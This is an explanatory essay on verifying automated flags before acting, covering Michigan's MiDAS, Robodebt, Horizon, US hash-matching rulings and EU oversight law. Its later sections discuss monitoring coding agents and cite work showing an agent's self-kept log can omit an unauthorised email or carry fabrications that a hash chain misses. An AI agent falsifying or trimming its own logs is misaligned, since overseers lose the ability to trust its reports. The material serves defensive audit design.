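From October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and their employers had reported. When it found one, it could issue a finding of fraud very quickly and without human involvement (Michigan Public, 2015). The penalty was four times the amount the claimant had allegedly received in error, plus interest. In 2014 the state's unemployment agency established more than 26,000 cases of fraud,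 over five times the yearly average.

The state later reviewed all the findings from this period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
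| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, the state reversed about 44,000 findings. Associated Press (2017) reports a higher figure of 93% for the computer-only cases, from an earlier review of more than 20,000 of them, about half the final number.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In these cases, the record may well have contained the mismatch that MiDAS reported, but the conclusion that it amounted to fraud was wrong. A decent check would have had to look for evidence of intent, because a difference between two wage figures does not establish it.

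Neither group of findings was precise enough to meet any sensible threshold for the penalty. Suppose that a correct finding averts harm equal to the overpayment and a wrong one costs the claimant only the fourfold penalty. The harm from a wrong finding (C) is then four times the benefit of a correct one (B), and the threshold is 80%. In the state's own review, 15% of the computer-only findings and 56% of the findings involving an investigator were correct.

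The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, but the system may also have referred a different kind of case to investigators. Their involvement certainly wasn't enough, because the state reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 cases with an investigator that it reviewed, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the agency had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a whole quarter.

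A hypothetical claimant earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, this is about $460 a week, so she appears to have worked during the weeks she claimed benefits. An investigator who looks at the same quarterly total finds the same apparent fraud.

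Only a weekly breakdown from the employer could settle such a case, and the agency said employers were often hard to persuade to supply one. During the review, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied the breakdown. It therefore reversed some findings for lack of evidence, without establishing that the person was innocent, and the reversal rates are best read as the share of findings the state could not support.

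The agency could sometimes have avoided the mistakes behind other reversals with little effort. In 15% of these reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. In 5%, there had been no overpayment, so there could have been no fraud.

In August 2015, Michigan stopped using a computer to decide fraud cases. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

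### Whether verification can keep up

Verifying every flag is manageable for the invented company, since it doesn't have to verify every session. The monitor with the 0.1% false positive rate produces about 190 flags a month. At half an hour each, they take 95 hours, a little over half of one reviewer's working time. The 1,089 flags from the less accurate monitor would take 545 hours, more than three reviewers' working time. Starting with the three-minute look would cut that to about 200 hours.

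If there are still too few reviewers, the company should choose a milder action rather than skip the check. It can log a flag or hold the upload for a fixed time, and save the checks for cases where it might suspend someone. Some real violations will then go without a lasting penalty.

Large platforms have a much harder problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company took down 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres in 2025. Checking each account for half an hour would take about 2,700 full-time reviewers, and even one minute each would take about 90. When thousands of accounts clearly belong to one operation, it makes more sense to verify how the system identified the operation, check a random sample of the accounts, and review an individual account in full if its owner objects.

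To act responsibly on flags without checking them, a platform needs to know its precision for each type of action, meaning the share of those actions that are correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the precision of removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. At 90%, there are nine correct removals for every wrongful one, so removing posts without a check is worthwhile as long as a wrongful removal does less than nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents. That seems plausible for most posts. But these figures cover pieces of content, not accounts, and a ban can do much more harm than a removal because someone can lose a business or years of contacts. The 90% figure therefore doesn't justify banning accounts without a check.

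Precision can also change quickly. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief part of the fourth quarter of 2025. If correct removals stayed constant, doubling the false positives would cut a precision of 90% to about 82%.

Meta's claims about its newer AI systems mostly compare them with people or older systems. Meta (2026) says that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while reducing mistakes by more than 60%. A spokesman later said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, figures that, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, come from internal tests. An employee quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says the models still remove harmless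 content and there is too little oversight for such a rapid rollout.

Both the company and the employee may be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people and still make many. If human staff were wrong in 10% of removals, a system that made 13% fewer mistakes would still be wrong in 8.7%. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company uses a new system once it consistently performs better than current methods. That is a reasonable test for replacing one system with another, but it does not show whether either is accurate enough to ban people without a check, which depends on B and C.

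### Why an appeal has to return to the record

An appeal lets a company focus its checking on the decisions people dispute, but it works only if it brings in something the original decision lacked. If the same monitor rereads the same transcript with the same instructions, it will usually repeat its answer whether the flag was right or wrong. A flag with a 47% chance of being right therefore still has about a 47% chance after a rejected appeal, even though the person who appealed now has two decisions against them.

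The Oversight Board reached the same conclusion about account bans, from more than 750 public comments. Many people wrote that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without human involvement. The Board calls much of this anecdotal, but states as a principle that repeating the same automated process with the same inputs is not an effective appeal. It wants users to be able to give their reasons in writing and platforms to prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a ban.

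Meta says its experts make the final decision on appeals of account disablement. That is hard to reconcile with many users' experience, though an automated stage may reject some appeals before a person sees them. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, appealed against a ban for fraud. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. Meta said its older tools, not the new AI, had banned the five accounts the newspaper raised.

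Rodney's case shows why an appeal has to examine more than the flagged material. If hackers posted the material, a reviewer would have to check the login history to see who controlled the account at the time, because rereading the post would only confirm that it broke the rules. Likewise, if the engineer in the example replies that build-relay belongs to the supplier that issued the key, the reviewer has to check the list of approved suppliers or the contract, since rereading the quoted command can't settle the question.

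Appeals in Michigan brought in new evidence because claimants could use a hearing to present facts the agency had lacked. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to a state audit, fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so this figure does not measure precision.

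Even a good appeals process corrects only the mistakes that people contest. The state counted 4,955 cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 in which nobody appealed, so about 7% of the findings went to appeal. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused claimants proper notice, which prevented them from appealing in time. If the invented company suspended agents on all 190 of its monthly flags and people contested 7% of the 100 or so wrongful suspensions, a faultless appeals process would correct about seven of them.

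## What the law requires before a flag is acted on

The law sometimes requires a person to check a flag even when the check would not otherwise be worthwhile. Some rules require only that a person make the decision, others require that person to have examined the underlying material, and a few require evidence from outside the automated system. In the United States, police who open a private file to see whether a flag is right may be conducting a search that requires a warrant.

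### How hash matching works

Most of the American cases concern images of child sexual abuse that people stored or sent through online services. Federal law does not require a provider to search for such material, but a provider that finds it must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that passes the reports to police. Google alone sent 547,875 reports in 2020, according to Judge Pan (2026) in *United States v. Johnson*.

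Google finds many of these files by comparing hashes, which are short strings of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Two copies of a file have the same hash, and with an exact hash, any change to an image changes the hash. Nobody can reconstruct the image from its hash.

A trained employee or contractor looks at an image, and if it appears to show abuse, Google stores its hash in a database. Google's computers then compare the hashes of newly uploaded files with those in the database. A match is a flag, and the new file is the record. Someone at Google sometimes opens the file before the company reports it, but often nobody does.

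### Whether police may open a matched file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private property. It does not restrict private parties. If a private party has already searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant, provided they go no further.

Two Supreme Court decisions set the limits of this private search doctrine. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a shipment of films reached the wrong recipient, who read the explicit descriptions on the boxes and held a film up to the light but could not make out what it showed. The FBI needed a warrant to project the films, because this revealed more than the recipient had seen. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. A federal agent could take the bags out again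 without a warrant, because he was virtually certain to learn nothing new.

Six federal appeals courts have decided which of these a hash match resembles, and they are split three to three.

The Fifth Circuit was the first to rule, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), on files that Microsoft's software had matched to known images. It allowed police to open the files without a warrant because opening them merely confirmed what the match had indicated. The court compared the search to the agent's chemical test of the powder in *Jacobsen*, which could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

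The Sixth Circuit reached the same result for a different reason in a 2020 case about two images a man had uploaded through Gmail. EPIC's *United States v. Miller*, a summary by a privacy organisation that filed a brief in the case, explains that Google's system passed the images on without human review, and that neither Google nor the government produced the matching algorithm. The court rejected the comparison with a chemical test and held instead that hash matching was so reliable that the detective was virtually certain to see the same images Google's employees had already seen. It also placed the burden of proof on the defendant, who had not challenged the technology's reliability in the trial court.

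Judge Berzon (2021) took the opposite view for the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson*. Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments. Its report gave each a category code but no description. An investigator opened the attachments without a warrant, then described them in detail when he applied for a warrant to search the email account. That search led to a search of Wilson's home.

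Berzon found that the investigator had learned much more by opening Wilson's attachments than the match revealed, and had used that information to obtain the warrant. No one had opened them before, and the government had not shown that they were exact duplicates of images Google's staff had seen. Even if they were, Google's staff had found those images in other people's files, which does not reduce Wilson's right to privacy in his own. The court vacated his conviction. A year earlier, a California state court had upheld the same search of the four images.

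Judge Raggi (2024), in *United States v. Maher*, agreed for the Second Circuit and explained that the chemical test is a poor comparison because it gives only a yes or a no. An officer who opens an image also sees who is in it and what they are doing, and if the match was wrong, may see something private and legal. Google had stated in its report on Ryan Maher's file that nobody at the company had viewed the file's entire contents, and NCMEC had labelled it "unconfirmed". Raggi accepted that a match may well give police strong grounds for a warrant, but held that they still have to apply for one.

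In *United States v. Lowers* (Thacker, 2026), the Fourth Circuit's ruling depended on which files a person had already opened. The account held 156 matched files. A Google reviewer had opened 31 of them, and under the court's rule police could have viewed those without a warrant. A detective opened at least three of the other 125, and the court held that this was an unlawful search.

The Eleventh Circuit joined the Fifth and Sixth in July 2026. In *United States v. Brillhart*, Judge Newsom (2026) reasoned that a hash is unlike the descriptions on the film boxes in *Walter* because a computer derives it from the image's data, and that a match therefore repeats an employee's earlier judgment about the same content. Newsom also argued that the test is whether the private party's search covered a particular file, and that if it did, police may examine the file more closely than the private party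 did.

Three weeks later, the District of Columbia Circuit declined to take sides on whether police need a warrant to open a flagged file. Google's video tool also flags videos that match a known video only in part or with slight changes, and Judge Pan knew of no court that had allowed police to open a file without a warrant after an inexact match. The detective in the case had opened three or four of about 220 files before a prosecutor questioned whether he needed a warrant. The detective then applied for one, but the magistrate refused because he thought it unnecessary. The appeals court assumed that the first viewing was unlawful but upheld the conviction because the detective had later relied on the magistrate's answer in good faith.

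Unlawful searches have often had little effect on the outcome of a case. Maher's conviction stood because the police had reasonably believed that they didn't need a warrant. Lowers's conviction stood because the evidence against him was found months later, after several intervening events. Police in the Second Circuit will find it harder to claim that they reasonably believed they didn't need a warrant now that the court has ruled.

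None of these decisions covers a language model that flags a file nobody has seen before. The courts that allow police to open a matched file rely on a person having viewed an identical one, and Newsom expressly left open whether a private search must involve a human at all. A language model's flag would probably fail even those courts' test, because it is an estimate and doesn't make the file's contents virtually certain. This matters most to services that hold other people's private files, while the invented company could choose to show the police its own session logs.

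### What a match proves

The Sixth Circuit cited a figure of 1 in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808 for the chance that two different files share a hash. Those odds don't prove guilt, because they apply to only one of the three claims in a flag, that the record contains what the monitor reports.

The hash's accuracy does not cover mistakes by the person who classified the original image. If one in 1,000 matches led back to a wrongly classified image, one in 1,000 flags would be wrong even with a perfect hash. If 500 users had the same misclassified file, that one mistake would lead Google's software to flag all 500. Thacker cites a 2024 case, *United States v. Holmes*, in which Facebook reported a match for material that did not meet the legal definition.

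A match also cannot identify who uploaded a file. In Thacker's case, the report first went to police in the wrong county. Police then traced the account's internet address to a family home, where they seized ten devices and found no abuse material on them. The uploader turned out to be a son who had moved out.

The figure also applies only to exact matching. In Brillhart's case, an investigator testified that two files with the same hash are the same file, and Newsom noted that there was no contrary evidence. But in Maher's and Lowers's cases, Google's declarations described a process that finds "exact or very similar" images. Google may use more than one tool, but a court can't apply the odds for exact matching to a tool that also accepts near matches.

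These differences in evidence affected the rulings. Thacker found no evidence of how accurate Google's matching was, partly because the government had waived a hearing where it could have presented some. The government's lawyer cited figures from other cases, but the court did not accept them as a substitute for proof. Raggi likewise wrote that a government that relies on such technology has to show that the technology is reliable. That requirement is sensible for any monitor, because error rates can change a lot from one setting to another.

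A judge considering a warrant, much like a reviewer with an evidence packet, cannot ask the right questions about a flag without knowing how it arose. According to Raggi, the application to search Maher's email did not mention that Google's report rested only on a match. By Berzon's account, the application in Wilson's case left out how Google had classified and identified the images.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

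European Union law regulates the decision that follows a flag. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

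If the invented company operated in the EU and dismissed an engineer because of a flag, the dismissal would have such effects. Suspending a coding agent normally would not, because that decision is not about a person.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee give token approval to every output. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In the example, an employee who saw only the heading, score and quotation before approving a dismissal would fall well short of this standard.

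Splitting the work between two companies does not necessarily avoid the rule either. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a complaint about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case said a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications.

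The Court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. Otherwise, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, because it did not make the final decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

A firm that sells monitoring software to employers could be in SCHUFA's position if its customers dismissed people largely because of its flags. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The share of false flags that an employer's reviewers reject would be a better measure of reliance than how often they agree with the monitor, since they may agree often because the monitor is precise.

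The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests a stricter working assumption, though it says it is not interpreting the law. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system makes the decisions and arrange oversight accordingly. One of the EDPS's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

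### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires providers of systems it classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output.

Article 14 does not require a reviewer to open the record before every decision. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, find that the Act gives providers of high-risk systems limited operational guidance. They also point out that a provider building on another company's model may lack technical information about it, which can make oversight harder for the organisation using the finished product. The same problem could arise with a monitor that runs on an outside company's language model.

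The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A waiver could therefore remove the second check in cases where a mistake might lead to arrest or deportation.

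Two people can also make the same mistake. If the system picks out an innocent person who closely resembles the suspect, both may look at the same two photographs and confirm the match. Article 26 partly addresses this for searches of recorded footage in criminal investigations. It prohibits decisions based solely on the system's output if they have adverse legal effects on a person.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

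### Facial recognition and independent evidence

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched a poor-quality still from the shop's security video with his old driving licence photo. Police had then shown a six-photo line-up that included him to a security contractor, who picked him. She had seen the theft only on the security video.

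Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to a settlement that changed its police procedures. Officers may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They also may not put the matched person in a line-up without independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city agreed to train its officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The settlement binds only Detroit, and the federal court could enforce it for four years.

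The software selects people who resemble the culprit, so even an honest witness at a line-up is likely to choose an innocent person whom it has selected. The line-up is therefore not independent evidence, though it may look that way because a person makes the choice.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the software found the right man, and that a witness picks the culprit out of a line-up 60% of the time. If police had found an innocent suspect for reasons unrelated to his appearance, the witness might pick him 10% of the time. Being picked would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the probability of guilt from 30% to 72%. If the software chose the innocent man because he resembled the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.2, and the probability of guilt would rise from 30% to 34%.

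In Robert Williams's case, the line-up was even weaker evidence, because the contractor had seen the thief only in the same video that the software had used. Williams's whereabouts at the time of the theft could have provided independent evidence.

In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after the same sequence, a facial recognition match followed by a photo line-up in which the victim picked him. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and that prosecutors later dropped the case. Comparing the match with her original description would have exposed the discrepancy before the line-up.

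### What counts as a check

| Rule | Minimum requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a matched file in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits | A person once viewed an identical file | The earlier classification was wrong |
| Opening a matched file in the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits | A person has viewed this very file, or a judge has issued a warrant | The viewer misjudges the file, or the judge receives an incomplete account |
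| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with authority to change the decision considers the relevant data | The data are wrong, or the person defers to the system |
| AI Act, Article 14, in general | A person is able to understand and override the system | The person never opens the record |
| AI Act, Article 14, for remote biometric identification | Two people separately confirm the match | A close resemblance misleads both |
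| Detroit settlement | Independent evidence supports an arrest | Police treat evidence that derives from the match as independent |

The American rules on matched files govern when police may examine evidence, a much earlier stage than arrest or conviction. A flag can therefore justify a warrant without being strong enough to justify punishment, just as the invented company needs less evidence to open a log than to suspend an agent.

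Michigan's unemployment fraud cases show how much the type of check matters. The investigators' decisions would have satisfied a rule that only required a person to take part. Many might also have satisfied a rule that required investigators to examine the record, since the quarterly wage totals misled investigators as well. A requirement for independent evidence of intent would have prevented many of the fraud findings.

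Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People are often unable to provide the oversight these rules expect, yet their presence makes it easier for an agency to justify a flawed system and to blame the reviewer when it fails. The EDPS similarly warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

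The law can require a good system as well as a reviewer. Article 15 of the AI Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. Removing the reviewer could do more harm than good. Michigan's findings held up more often when an investigator had been involved, although those cases may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to show, before they adopt it, that the proposed human oversight works. He does not argue for leaving people out. His criticism is convincing against rules that only require a person to be present or able to intervene, because an organisation can comply with them without detecting any errors. It is less convincing against the Detroit rule, because a judge can ask what evidence the police have apart from the match, and the answer does not depend on how carefully an officer compared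 two photographs.

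## Checking that the record is sound

Opening the record is not enough, as Michigan's averaged wages showed. A reviewer also has to know how the record came about.

### Five checks

The table applies five checks to the flag about DEPLOY_KEY. Their order matters because comparing timestamps is of little use if the log comes from the wrong system.

| Question | What to open | What a failure looks like |
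|---|---|---|
| Where did the record come from? | The name of the program that wrote the log, and a list of the programs that have processed it since | The "log" is a summary that the agent wrote when it finished |
| Could anyone have altered it? | The list of accounts that can write to the log; its signatures; a copy that someone else holds | The agent can edit the folder that contains its own log |
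| Does it cover the whole event? | The start and end of the session; the company's record of outbound traffic | The traffic record shows four uploads and the session log shows three |
| Do times and identities match? | The clock and time zone of each system; the list of people and programs that use the account | The upload comes before the session begins, or several agents share one account |
| Did anyone infer a value instead of observing it? | The definition of each field that matters, and the measurement behind it | A program filled the field with an average, a default or a guess |

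*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates such checks with a case constructed for teaching. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm claims that a person approves every external email. Under the firm's policy, a person must approve a permission naming the recipient and the file before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm. A separate authorisation server issues and logs each permission. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission. The email therefore broke the policy. The confirmation shows only that the agent's interface logged an approval under somebody's account.

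An entry's provenance includes the time a program wrote it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that each entry should contain under compliance guidance, among them the agent, the person who authorised the action, the data, the operation and the time.

Under the guidance, the program should also write each entry when the event happens. If it reconstructs an entry after the work is finished, that entry is a summary and can be wrong in the same ways as any other summary.

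Many logs use a hash chain to make edits detectable. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the next. But whoever controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash, and the links will all match again. To detect this, someone else has to hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the chain's latest hash at a known time.

A hash chain also can't reveal an event that never entered the log. In Zhao's case, every external email has to pass through the firm's mail gateway, which recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account. The agent's log has only three, yet its signatures and hash chain are valid. Tracing each entry in the agent's log to the gateway's log tests whether the email went out, and tracing each gateway entry back tests whether the agent's log is complete. Entries can also disappear without tampering.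 Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a software bug in the English courts service that caused evidence to vanish or appear to vanish.

Accurate timestamps matter most when a rule depends on the order of events. For one email that met the policy, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock had been ten seconds fast, the approval would have appeared to come after the delivery, and a monitor could reasonably have flagged a violation that never happened.

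Zhao also can't yet tell whether the agent sent the fourth email at the gateway. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. But the account is shared, so a person may have sent it. Zhao leaves the question open until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, settles it.

Inferred values are easy to miss because they look just like observed ones. Suppose the invented company's log labels build-relay "external". The program that writes the log may apply this label to every host missing from a list of internal machines, including a server that the company set up yesterday and hasn't yet added to the list. So the reviewer has to find out who operates the host.

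### Why an independently kept log helps

The party under review may have written the record, and Zhao proves a limit on what such a record can establish. Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, both with valid permissions. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without permission and left it out of the log. The log is identical either way, so nobody who reads only this log can rightly conclude that every email had permission. A gateway outside the agent's control would record any third email, so a reviewer could use the gateway's record to tell the two cases apart.

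Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), who inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. The result shows that a hash chain can be valid even when the record is false. It can't show how often an outside log would miss falsification in practice, because the experimenters created these faults themselves.

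Proving one violation takes less evidence than proving there were none. One authentic email is enough to show that the agent broke the rule, if the log of permissions is complete. To show that the agent never broke it, a reviewer needs a record that would have captured any violation. In the DEPLOY_KEY case, a valid permission could clear the flagged upload, but the agent's own log could not clear all its other uploads that month.

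Zhao's proofs assume that the independent record is accurate and that the agent can't alter it, but neither is guaranteed. If the company's traffic record and session log pass through the same faulty software, both may contain the same error. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US standards agency NIST has identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap and called for logs that the agents themselves can't easily tamper with. The same work warns that a complete log may contain personal data and access credentials, which makes it a valuable target. Zhao proposes keeping only the fields needed to check the policy, and limiting who can read them and for how long.

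### Why faulty records crowd the queue

Corrupted records can produce most of the flags even when they are rare. Suppose the invented company's logging software sometimes merges two simultaneous sessions, so that a permitted use of a key in one appears beside an upload to an outside host from the other. Suppose also that this corrupts 1% of the logs and that the monitor flags half of those. On sound logs, the monitor still detects 90% of violations and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

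| Sessions | Number | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sound log, real violation | 99 | 89 |
| Sound log, no violation | 98,901 | 99 |
| Corrupted log | 1,000 | 500 |
| All | 100,000 | 688 |

About 73% of the flags come from corrupted logs, and only about 13% are real violations. Without the corruption, precision would be 47%.

A more accurate monitor can't fix this if it reads the same logs. Even a monitor that made no mistakes on sound logs would flag the merged ones, because they appear to show a violation, so its precision would be about 17%. Reducing the share of corrupted logs from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, raising the original monitor's precision to about 38%.

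The corruption would also inflate the company's estimate of precision if its checkers opened only the session logs. They would uphold the 89 true flags along with all 500 flags from merged logs, and report a precision of 86%. High precision measured against a single log may therefore show only that the monitor reads that log well.

Faulty records often share a cause, so they are easier to find in groups than one at a time. Reviewers can group flags by machine, hour and version of the logging software, then compare a few from each group with the traffic record. A sudden rise from 190 flags a month to 688 would be another clue, though a fault that had existed from the start wouldn't cause one. Once the company has repaired the logs, it should run the monitor on them again rather than dismiss the whole batch, which could include a real violation.

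### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme treated an inferred value as an observed one. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the welfare department took each person's annual income from tax data, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Consider someone who earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claimed benefits in the other 13, when she earned nothing.

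| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

She correctly declared no earnings while on benefits, but the comparison makes it look as if she hid A$13,000. The tax office's annual figure and the division are both correct. The error is the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. As in Michigan, only figures for each period, such as fortnightly payslips, could reveal this error.

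Peter Whiteford analysed Robodebt for the Royal Commission that investigated it. In The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he explains that averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. A student who finishes in December and starts a job in January has half a year of study and half a year of wages in the same Australian tax year. Averaging treats some of those wages as if the student had earned them while studying.

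Robodebt required recipients to disprove the result. Previously, according to a passage from the Royal Commission's report quoted by Self-Employed Australia, department staff examined the file, contacted the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Recipients who did not supply details to contradict the figure faced a debt and possibly an automatic 10% penalty. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, they often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself.

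This arrangement made a missing payslip count as evidence of a debt. It also left former employees to find payroll records that their employers can usually produce more easily.

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some of them may still have been overpaid, but income averaging could not establish by how much. Whiteford recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had warned about the method in 2017. In the preface reproduced by Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called income averaging "without other evidence" a patently unreliable way to determine entitlement.

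The qualification about other evidence matters, since the department could reasonably have used averaging to choose whose earnings to check.

### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, whose branches were mostly run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon reported a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900, and many people went to prison for theft or false accounting.

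Suppose Horizon reports that a branch should hold £30,000 and a count finds £25,000. Either £5,000 is missing, or Horizon has recorded a transaction that didn't happen, for example by entering one deposit twice. Counting the cash again won't show which. An investigator would need evidence from outside Horizon, such as customers' receipts or a bank's records.

Since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended this presumption for mechanical instruments in 1997 and made clear that it included computers, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 excluded computer evidence unless the party relying on it showed that the computer was reliable. PROBabLE Futures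 (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, considers both rules outdated.

The Expert Witness Institute explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, which shifts the burden to whoever relies on its output. But the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the information subpostmasters needed to produce such evidence, including Horizon's known faults and the detailed data behind each shortfall. In the February 2026 *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a member of the House of Lords said that a lone defendant could neither detect hidden flaws nor look inside the "black box". Even a large group found it hard, and Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to prevent subpostmasters from proving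 that Horizon was at fault.

The case for the presumption is practical. Former ministers quoted in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* argued that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, and that changing the rule could delay trials and impede prosecutions. Trials would certainly take longer if prosecutors had to prove in every case that each phone and camera was reliable.

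Most computers work, but most of the computer records behind accusations may still be unsound. In the invented company, 99% of all session logs are sound but only 27% of the flagged ones are, because the corruption itself triggers flags. Similarly, a software fault that creates a shortfall brings an honest subpostmaster to the investigators' attention, and under the presumption, the record that caused the accusation is then treated as sound.

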